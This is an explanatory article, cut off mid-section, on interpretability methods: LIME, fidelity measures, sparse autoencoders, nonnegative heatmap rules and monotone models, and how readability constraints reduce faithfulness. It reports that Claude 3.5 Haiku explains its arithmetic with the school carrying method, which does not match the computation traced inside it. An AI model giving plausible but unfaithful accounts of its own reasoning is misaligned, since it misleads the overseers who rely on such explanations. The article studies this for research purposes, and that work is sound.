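# Explanations of AI models constrained to be readable, and what they lose in faithfulness

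## What makes an explanation readable, what makes it faithful, and how each is measured

Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. These models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and what they learn is stored in too many numbers for anyone to read directly. An explanation is a shorter account that a person can understand, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against a loan, a small decision tree, or a sentence of English. Making an account readable usually requires a format constraint, which is a restriction on its form, such as a limit on the number of reasons. The model has no such restriction, so an explanation that does may describe it less accurately.

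An explanation can read well and still be wrong about its model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When a user asks how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. That explanation is clear, familiar and arithmetically correct, but it does not match the computation that researchers traced inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path estimates roughly how large the sum is, a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two then combine. It suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such text to imitate. Anthropic estimates that the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

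### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

The target model is the model being explained, here Claude 3.5 Haiku. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the target model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation about carrying the 1 is highly plausible but not faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind to have. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is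 wrong. People will trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they will make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the model used. Success at a task therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Neither can people's ratings, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it.

Intelligibility, a separate property, is how well a person can follow an explanation and use it to predict the model's behavior. A table of forty weights may look authoritative but still leave a reader unable to predict what the model would do. A rule such as "refuse everyone under 25" is easy to apply, even if the reader doubts that a bank's model works that way.

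Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation should be expected to be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, "so it by definition loses information", and for some inputs it will differ from that reasoning. They therefore consider the usual practice of declaring a method unfaithful on the basis of a counterexample unproductive. They would instead ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and on which inputs. Their argument assumes that the explanation is smaller than what it explains, since a complete printout of a small decision tree loses no information about the tree.

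### LIME's objective

One common way to explain a model is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target model either on all inputs or only near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain a classifier's label for a document, LIME deletes random subsets of the document's words and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's outputs from which words remain. If the simple model is linear, it gives each word a weight. These weights are attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output.

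The general objective chooses the explanation ξ(x) of an input x as follows:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the target model and G is the class of candidate explanations, for instance all linear models or all decision trees. The term π_x defines the neighbourhood of x, by giving each altered copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance from x. L is the unfaithfulness of g within that neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

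L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the readable version of z, a list of which words are present. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. It can work as a price, so that each extra weight must earn its place through a better fit. It can also work as a wall, as in LIME's own text experiments, where Ω is infinite above a fixed number of words. A wall of that sort is a format constraint in the strict sense.

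The choice of G, the class of models allowed as explanations, and of the readable version of the input limits what an explanation can express before any fitting starts. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains images by the presence or absence of patches, and no combination of patches can express a tone that covers the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the target model is highly non-linear even close to the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

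### What a constraint costs

The objective suggests a way to put a number on the loss. Let C be the set of explanations that obey some constraint. The cost of the constraint is the extra error of the best explanation that obeys it, compared with the best one that need not:

cost(C) = min of L over G ∩ C − min of L over G

On the data used for fitting, this number cannot be negative. Every explanation in G ∩ C is also in G, so the best explanation in G is at least as good as the best in G ∩ C. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, prove the same inequality for classifiers that learn from labelled examples. They decline to define interpretability and treat it only as membership of an approved subset. Since the proof uses nothing else about the subset, it also applies to surrogates, which learn from the target model's outputs. The number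 is zero if some explanation that obeys the constraint is as good as the best one in G.

A constrained explanation can be more faithful than an unconstrained one on data it was not fitted to. Suppose a target model outputs 1 at the input 1 and 0 at every other input, G contains all straight lines, and C allows only flat ones. An explainer samples the inputs 0 and 1 with equal weight. The best line in G, g(t) = t, passes through both points and has a squared error of 0. The best flat line sits at 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25, so the constraint raises the error by 0.5. At the new inputs 2 and 3, the target outputs 0 both times. The sloping line predicts 2 and 3, for an error of 4 + 9 = 13, while the flat line's error is again 0.5, which is 12.5 lower.

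Dziugaite and colleagues explain such reversals by dividing error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error of the best model in a class, which a constraint can raise but never lower. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a worse model because the data were few or unrepresentative, and a constraint often lowers it by making the class smaller. The constraint reduces total error when it lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation error. With enough data, estimation error is small with or without the constraint, and the advantage disappears. Such reversals are therefore probably rarer for surrogates than for models trained on scarce labels, since an explainer can query the target model as often as time allows. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, drew 15,000 samples per explanation in their simulated experiments.

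The formula assumes that both minima are found, but constraints can make that harder, so the measured difference may partly reflect a failed search. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three "and" clauses joined by "or". Unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules from data and also present its answer in that compact form. An efficient algorithm does exist if the answer may take a longer, less readable form. LIME's limit on the number of words also makes an exact solution impractical, so the method uses an approximate one.

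### Constraining the explanation or constraining the model

A decision tree three questions deep can be either a model or an explanation of one, with a different drawback in each case. If a bank trains the tree to decide loan applications, the tree is the target model, and the questions on the path to an applicant's outcome explain the decision exactly. The bank may lose accuracy, though, because a more complicated model might have predicted defaults better. If the bank instead decides with a neural network and then fits the tree to the network's decisions, the network's accuracy is unaffected, but every disagreement between the tree and the network is an error in the explanation of how the bank decides.

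Constraining an explanation to be readable makes it less faithful. If the model itself is constrained instead, it may lose accuracy. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability trade off only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Explaining a model after the fact avoids that trade-off, but doubts about the explanation's reliability remain, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers readable models for high-stakes decisions.

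Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning, so having a readable part does not make a model readable as a whole.

### Sparse autoencoders

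Researchers often want to explain what happens inside a language model as well as its outputs. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers suppose that the model represents more concepts than a list has entries by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible lists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network meant to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros. Each nonzero entry is the strength of one SAE feature, which is a learned direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. A standard SAE learns by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second adds up the strengths, and λ sets their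 weight. Like LIME's objective, this has one term for error and one for complexity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote activations of the small language model Gemma-2-2B using 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Researchers then usually give each feature a short verbal label. The language model itself does not change, so the constraint applies to the explanation, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct has no label.

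### The measures

Nobody knows the true computation of most target models, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. The broadest is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match what the target model does. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers who rely on fidelity assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The sum of 36 and 59 is a counterexample. If an explanation describes the model as carrying the 1, it correctly predicts the model's answer of 95 and has perfect fidelity on that sum, even though the model uses a different procedure.

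The usual measure of fidelity for local surrogates is R², which compares the surrogate's squared error on altered copies of the input with the error of a constant guess. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), a value of 1 means a perfect local approximation, and a negative value means the surrogate does worse than the constant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier that predicts income from US census records. Over 120 people the median R² was 0.545, so a typical explanation left almost half of the local variation unaccounted for, and 20.3% of explanations fell below 0.5. R² can also stay almost the same when the explanations change. When Patel fed the classifier a very coarse version of each person's age, LIME's attribution to age typically moved more than three times as far as it does between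 two runs on identical input, but the median R² only fell from 0.545 to 0.544. The altered copies also may not resemble any real person, and a good fit on unrealistic inputs is weak evidence of a good fit on realistic ones.

Erasure tests evaluate attributions by removing parts of the input. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the tester removes the explanation's highest-ranked features. Sufficiency is how close the output stays to the original when only those features remain. Both tests fit the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, that each part of the input contributes separately. If either of two words is enough to trigger an output, deleting one of them changes nothing, so a correct attribution to that word looks wrong.

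For SAEs, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Some papers, such as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), report the ratio itself, where lower is better. FVE can be high even when the SAE has found the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reached an FVE of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger test with 16,384 known directions and found that the SAE design with the best features reconstructed activations poorly. Another design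 improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlap between directions, without learning the true ones.

Loss recovered asks whether the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces its activations. A model's loss is its penalty for poor next-word predictions, so lower is better:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) defines this scale so that an SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. A high percentage is easy to reach because replacing a layer's output with zeros can wreck a model's predictions. If the loss is 3 normally and 12 with zeros, a reconstruction that raises it to 3.9 still recovers 90%, although that increase is a serious drop in ability. The score also measures only the effect on the model's predictions, not whether anyone can understand the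 features.

The automated interpretability score is meant to fill that gap. A language model labels a feature based on passages where the feature is active, and a language model then uses the label to predict which new passages will activate it. In the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, the score is the share of correct predictions. It tests whether the label fits the feature, but not whether the feature affects the target model's behavior. When Korznikov and colleagues held parts of an SAE at or near random values, they still got a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also score close to SAEs trained on trained models.

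The scoring procedure itself adds noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices changed scores more than the design of the SAE did. On the small language model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in one version of the score, and SAE design for less than 7%. A small difference between two published scores is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is more readable than the other.

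Researchers can also use forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and guesses the target model's output without access to the model. This is the most direct test of intelligibility, and it gives a kind of fidelity score to explanations that cannot generate predictions themselves, such as a paragraph of prose. But participants may guess correctly from their own knowledge. Someone who can tell a positive film review from a negative one will often predict a sentiment classifier's output whatever the explanation contains. The test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, and even then it shows only whether the explanation helped people predict outputs.

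### Where the error falls

Papers report nearly all of these measures as averages, which don't show where the errors are. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. The directions they missed were rare, so missing them lowered the FVE only slightly. Automated interpretability scores have a similar problem. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores barely changed between conditions, yet under three of their four scoring methods, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who picks individual features to inspect or monitor relies on those features' own scores, which the average hides.

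This matters most to an overseer, a person or system that uses an explanation to decide whether to trust, correct or stop a model. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define the consistency of an explanation for a single input as the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction. Averaging these values over inputs gives a score for the whole system, but an overseer can still inspect each value separately. Both the average and the separate values depend on which inputs occur in practice. They note that an explanation that ignores marsupials may be reasonable for an animal recogniser in North America but not in Australia. If such an explanation is wrong about every marsupial and right about every other animal, its fidelity is 99% on a collection where 1% of the animals are marsupials,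 and 50% where half are.

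## Explanations built only from positive parts (nonnegativity)

Some explanations allow only parts that add to a total. This constraint, called nonnegativity, makes an explanation easier to read because no part can cancel another. If a score of 2 is a sum of positive parts, each part lies between 0 and 2 and makes up a definite share of the score. If parts may be negative, the same score could come from +90 and −88, and neither number means much without the other.

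The best-known demonstration is nonnegative matrix factorization, which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung presented in 1999. They arranged photographs of faces in a table V, with one column per face and one row per pixel, and approximated it by a product WH. Each column of W is a basic image, and each column of H lists how much of each basic image goes into one face. If negative numbers are allowed, the standard method produces basic images that look like ghostly whole faces, and rebuilding a face means adding some and subtracting others. Lee and Seung required every number in W and H to be at least zero, and the basic images were then parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and mouths. Under this rule, no basic image can cancel what another adds to a pixel, so basic images that cover a small area are easier to reuse across many faces.

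Requiring nonnegative weights can make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a bank's model adds 3 points for a steady income and subtracts 2 for existing debts. Applicants with neither score 0, those with only an income score 3, those with only debts score −2, and those with both score 1. A linear explanation with weights of either sign reproduces these scores exactly. If the weights must be nonnegative, the best explanation has a baseline of −1, a weight of 3 for income and a weight of 0 for debts, so it leaves debts out. It is wrong by one point for every applicant, and if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, R² falls from 1 to 0.69.

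The explainer can avoid this loss by replacing "debts" with "no debts". A baseline of −2, plus 3 for income and 2 for having no debts, is exact and has only positive weights. A positive-only explanation can therefore either omit negative evidence or restate it as a positive part with the opposite meaning. Several popular heatmap methods omit it, while sparse autoencoders tend to represent it as a separate feature.

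### Heatmaps that discard negative evidence

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label, such as "Persian cat". A heatmap colors the pixels that mattered most for one of those scores. Many methods produce it by backpropagation, which starts from the score and works back through the network's layers to the pixels, giving every unit a number. In ordinary backpropagation, that number is the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the unit's value changed slightly. Heatmaps of gradients often look like noise. Some methods produce cleaner heatmaps by discarding negative numbers during backpropagation.

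Guided backpropagation sets negative numbers to zero at each layer before passing the rest down:

r_l = W_lᵀ [M_l r_(l+1)]⁺

Here r_l holds the numbers for the units in layer l, W_l holds the weights, M_l blanks out units that were inactive for this image, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative entries with zero.

The z⁺ rule belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out among the units below. Suppose a unit received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three units in the previous layer. The z⁺ rule leaves out the −2 and divides the unit's relevance into shares of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. In general, if z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, unit i receives

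R_i = Σ_j ( [z_ij]⁺ ÷ Σ_k [z_kj]⁺ ) · R_j

A signed version of the rule, LRP_z, divides by the full total of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and gives shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1. These also add up to 1, but they are harder to interpret because one unit receives more than the whole.

### Why the later layers stop mattering

At each layer, the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of nonnegative shares. The heatmap is therefore C·v, where C is the product of these matrices and v marks the label that the user wants explained. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves that a product of nonnegative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one as it grows longer, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of a rank-one matrix all point in the same direction.

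A rank-one matrix can be written as C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), which is c times a single number. So v can change the heatmap's brightness or sign, but not its pattern. Differences in brightness are also lost, because software rescales heatmaps before displaying them. The layers nearest the output determine which label the network predicts, but they affect the heatmap only through v and the right-hand end of the product, so their influence is lost too.

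The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] shows how quickly this can happen. Divided by 3, it describes a layer in which each unit gets two thirds of its positive input from one unit below and one third from the other. The cosine of the angle between its columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), is 0.80, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the columns (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.976. Multiplying by the original matrix again gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997.

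Suppose one label puts all its relevance on the first unit and another label puts all of it on the second. After three layers, the first label's relevance is split 52% to 48% between the two units, and the other label's is split 48% to 52%. After ten layers, both splits differ from 50–50 by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Sixt and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The columns of a nonnegative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another nonnegative matrix produces positive mixtures of those columns, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows with each layer until only one direction is left. Matrices with negative entries can avoid this narrowing. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees has the columns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are at right angles. A product of any number of rotations is another rotation, so its columns are still at right angles, and two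 labels that start with different relevance still have different relevance at the pixels.

The columns of a nonnegative matrix can be at right angles only if no two have nonzero entries in the same row, so that each unit passes its relevance to a separate group of units. The theorem excludes this case, but convolutional layers come close to it because they process each part of an image using only nearby values. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect fully connected layers to converge fastest. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the whole image, and those whose filters cover a single position converge only within that position. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size in any particular network.

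### Randomization tests

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues used a test that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back. This changes the network's outputs, so a faithful heatmap should change too. Sixt and colleagues ran the test on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two widely used image classifiers, and compared the heatmaps using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

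Guided backpropagation, the methods that use the z⁺ rule, and several others that change the backpropagation rule gave nearly the same heatmap even after some convolutional layers had random weights. With the z⁺ rule, a random last layer sometimes reversed the heatmap's sign, which a rank-one matrix allows. Heatmaps from the other methods changed, so those methods passed the test. DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified rule to pass. The signed rule LRP_z also passed, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method because, in networks of the usual kind, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods that only query the model from outside, such as LIME, do not multiply these matrices and so cannot fail in this way.

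The same methods also failed when the network stayed intact and only the label changed. Their heatmaps for the correct label and a random label had a similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. For a test photograph showing both a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule produced almost indistinguishable heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Anyone who saw only one of them could easily mistake it for the evidence for that label.

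An experiment on DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that the missing negative values cause the problem. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference, such as a blurred copy, and tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction and changed nothing else, the heatmaps converged as the theory predicts.

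Another LRP rule includes negative evidence, weighting positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. It still converged at the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Large enough values of α and β prevented convergence and restored the influence of the later layers, but they also made the heatmaps noisy and harder to read.

Other researchers had noticed that these heatmaps barely depend on the label and had proposed repairs, such as subtracting the heatmap for all other labels. According to Sixt and colleagues, such repairs make the output look more specific to the label but don't stop the convergence. They suggest the problem went largely unnoticed because standard image collections usually show one kind of object per picture, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right for the correct label. They also think some uses may suffer little. For example, small local details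 in a brain scan may be enough to indicate Alzheimer's disease, and little in the rest of the scan counts against it.

### An explanation that does not need nonnegative matrices

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which removes negative numbers from the signal but leaves negative weights in the matrices. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, show that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both remove terms that would pull the backward signal away from the network's activations. As a result, the signal increasingly resembles the input image as it travels down through the layers, whatever the weights are.

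Their argument starts with one layer of units that have random weights. A unit is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the image. Adding up the weights of many active units, all with positive coefficients, gives roughly the image itself, because the components perpendicular to the image cancel out. The ordinary gradient mixes positive and negative coefficients, so the image cancels out too. Zheng and colleagues prove that the sum approximates the image, apart from its brightness, if there are enough units and the random weights have no preferred direction. They also prove that a signal aligned with one layer's activations produces better alignment in the layer below than a random signal does. Replacing learned weights with random ones does not interrupt this process, so the heatmap still looks like the image.

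On this account, the heatmaps are somewhat more informative than the rank-one theorem implies. In a trained VGG-16, the heatmap of a bird kept the bird's edges but not the leaves and branches behind it. With random weights, the same network's heatmap kept more of the whole picture. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the heatmap shows what information from the image reaches the decision, rather than how much each pixel counted for the label. On their account, these methods also do well in erasure tests because highlighted pixels feed many active units, so deleting them disturbs the prediction even if the same pixels would be highlighted for any other label.

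Zheng and colleagues also tested the two accounts against each other. They set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomizing them. The heatmaps then lost much of their content, although they had taken the rank-one theory to predict no change. That reading is stricter than the theorem, which describes an infinite chain of layers. In a real convolutional network, relevance that starts in only a few places may never spread over the whole image. The experiment shows that some changes to the top layers do affect the heatmaps, but both mechanisms could still operate in the z⁺ rule.

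### How sparse autoencoders come to exclude negative values

Most sparse autoencoders also allow only nonnegative strengths for their features. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace this to the penalties behind the common designs. For given activations x, the ideal strengths z minimise

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

The columns of D are the feature directions, b is a constant offset, and R is a penalty that favors having few active features. One can approach the minimum by starting with every strength at zero and taking a step that reduces the reconstruction error. This gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), which measures how far the activations extend along each direction. The next step replaces u with the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z), a compromise between closeness to u and a low penalty. An SAE's encoder carries out these two steps once, with its own learned weights.

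Three choices of R lead to three standard designs. All three include the requirement that no strength is below zero.

| Penalty on the strengths | What happens to each entry of u | SAE design |
|---|---|---|
| Their sum | Becomes u − λ, or 0 if that is negative | ReLU |
| The number that are not zero | Stays if it is at least √(2λ), otherwise becomes 0 | JumpReLU |
| No more than k may differ from zero | Stays if it is positive and among the k largest, otherwise becomes 0 | TopK |

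Keeping an entry u adds λ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds u²/2. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile once u reaches √(2λ), which is the JumpReLU threshold.

Suppose u = (2, 0.5, −3) and λ = 0.5. ReLU gives (1.5, 0, 0), while JumpReLU and TopK with k = 1 both give (2, 0, 0). All three discard the −3, which is the largest entry in absolute value. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, TopK leaves a squared error of 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. Keeping only the −3 would leave 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 with the same number of active features, so the extra error comes from the ban on negative values.

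An SAE can recover the −3 by learning another feature that points in the opposite direction, with a strength of 3. If one direction in the model's activations runs from female to male, a nonnegative SAE therefore needs a "male" feature and a "female" feature, while an SAE that allowed negative strengths could use one feature for both. The pair loses no information, and only one of the two needs to be active at a time. But it takes up two places in the SAE's dictionary (its full set of features), and the format doesn't show that the two features are opposites.

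### When two opposed features are the best solution

Some variables need only one feature instead of a pair. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out the best nonnegative code for a single number that varies between inputs. The code never needs more than two features, and when it uses two, they point in opposite directions. When the penalty λ is very small, one feature is best if the number is above its minimum less than half the time, and two are best if it is above its minimum more than half the time.

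The reason is that, when reconstruction is nearly perfect, the penalty is the average distance between the data and the offset b, which is smallest when b is the median. For the values 0, 0, 0, 5 and 6, the median is 0 and no value lies below it, so one upward feature is enough, and the total distance is 5 + 6 = 11. For the values 0, 0, 4, 5 and 6, the median is 4, so an SAE with that offset needs one feature for the values above 4 and another for those below. The total distance is then 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11, compared with 15 for a single upward feature with an offset of 0.

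By this reasoning, a feature for a particular programming language would need no opposite, because most text does not contain that language, so the typical value is also the lowest. But if most words are neutral in gender, while some lean male and others lean female, the median lies in the middle and the best nonnegative code has two features.

Dorrell uses the result to explain an earlier finding by Sun and colleagues. In SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2, features active on 10–50% of inputs came in opposed pairs, but the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative strengths. So a pair of opposed features in an SAE doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself represents two things. But the proof covers a single variable and an ideal encoder, while a trained SAE has thousands of features and a simpler encoder that may miss the optimum.

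### Allowing both signs

Zhu and colleagues removed the nonnegativity requirement but kept the limit on the number of active features. Their design, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. In the example above, with k = 1, it keeps the −3. In one example they give, a learned feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In most settings, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error and the best loss recovered. They also scored the SAEs on six tasks at two layers of each model, such as removing a spurious association or finding a known concept among the features. AbsTopK came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven.

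Zhu and colleagues also tested steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its activations along a chosen direction. They steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B toward safer responses to harmful requests, then measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without steering, the models scored 77.3 and 52.2. Steering with TopK or JumpReLU features lowered the scores by 1.6 to 4.0 points, while AbsTopK features lowered them by 0.9 to 1.4. AbsTopK was also slightly ahead of the other two SAEs on safety in all four tests. It roughly matched a method that takes the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, which must be labeled for the concept.

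These results support the claim that nonnegativity reduces fidelity to some extent, but they don't show whether signed features are as easy to read as nonnegative ones. Zhu and colleagues left out the automated interpretability score because other researchers had questioned its reliability, and none of their other tests measures whether a short label fits a feature.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) modifies the gated SAE, a design that decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. In the modified version, a feature is off when its input is near zero and otherwise takes a positive or negative strength along a single direction. If a fraction p of a dictionary's features come in opposed pairs, merging the pairs reduces the number of features from H to H(1 − p/2). The new design stores three additional numbers per feature,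 but each direction in the models studied has 2,048 numbers, so merging saves space overall once about 0.3% of features are in pairs.

A sign-aware SAE with 16,384 features had an R² between 0.008 lower and 0.022 higher than that of an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768. The comparison covered three places inside each of two language models, with an average of 64 features active. The smaller SAE's result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the larger one's features were dead, meaning almost never active. In a related comparison, 73% were dead at one of the six places.

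Comparing SAEs of equal size isolates the effect of allowing both signs. In these comparisons, the sign-aware design raised R² by 0.017 and 0.013 on the outputs of the models' MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately. It lowered R² by 0.006 to 0.008 on the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between words. The remaining two comparisons were nearly tied. Whether nonnegativity reduces fidelity therefore depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs.

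### Whether the two signs belong together

The case for signed features depends on opposite directions having opposite meanings, as with male and female. If the two meanings are unrelated, a nonnegative SAE correctly lists them as separate features, and the label for a single signed feature would have to describe two unrelated concepts.

Wieciech and colleagues checked this with a blinded audit, in which judges looked for an opposition they could name between the two sides of a feature. The judges rarely found one, whether in the sign-aware SAEs, the other designs, or pairs of features in ordinary SAEs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. In one example, a feature has mentions of Parent Revolution, an American education campaign, on one side and mentions of media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. They conclude that using both signs mainly saves space and that an axis like male–female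 is the exception.

Research on individual neurons, which are units of the model itself and can be studied without an SAE, also tends to treat the signs separately. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies a gate by another number that can be positive or negative, so its output can have either sign. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives estimates for "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

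Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The estimate therefore supports writing a separate label for each sign, but it does not measure how often the two labels would be opposites. Other criticism of the essay concerns how many neurons a model uses at once. For example, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest.

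Separate labels are useful only if the explanation includes the negative side. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When one neuron's activation is negative, it makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An explanation based only on the neuron's positive activations would miss this effect.

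Signed features may still be better for controlling a model, even if they are no easier to label. Wieciech and colleagues found that a single signed feature worked like a dial when they intervened on it, moving the model's behavior one way or the other, while a pair of "opposite" nonnegative features did not. One way to accommodate both findings is to have the SAE store one signed direction and to label each sign separately.

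## Effects that may run in only one direction (monotonicity)

A linear explanation with only nonnegative weights can never give a lower score when one of its inputs rises. Monotonicity keeps this guarantee but does not require a straight line. A feature's effect is monotone if it runs in only one direction. As the feature increases, the output may rise quickly, slowly or not at all, but it may never fall. In symbols, f is increasing in a feature if

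f(…, x, …) ≤ f(…, x′, …) whenever x ≤ x′

where all other inputs are the same on both sides. Swapping ≤ for ≥ in the first inequality defines a decreasing effect.

The constraint is popular in lending because it lets lenders summarize a complicated curve in a short sentence, such as "more debt never lowers the risk", which holds for every applicant if nothing else about them changes. Lenders often have to give reasons for refusing a loan, and a U-shaped effect makes this awkward. In Garve's thread *Monotone models*, a discussion among users and developers of the modeling software InterpretML, one user in a regulated industry notes that a lender might have to tell an applicant that their debt was both too high and too low. Bank supervisors also want models to make economic sense. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) lists monotonicity alongside interpretability as an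 important part of a model's "conceptual soundness".

### How boosted trees enforce it

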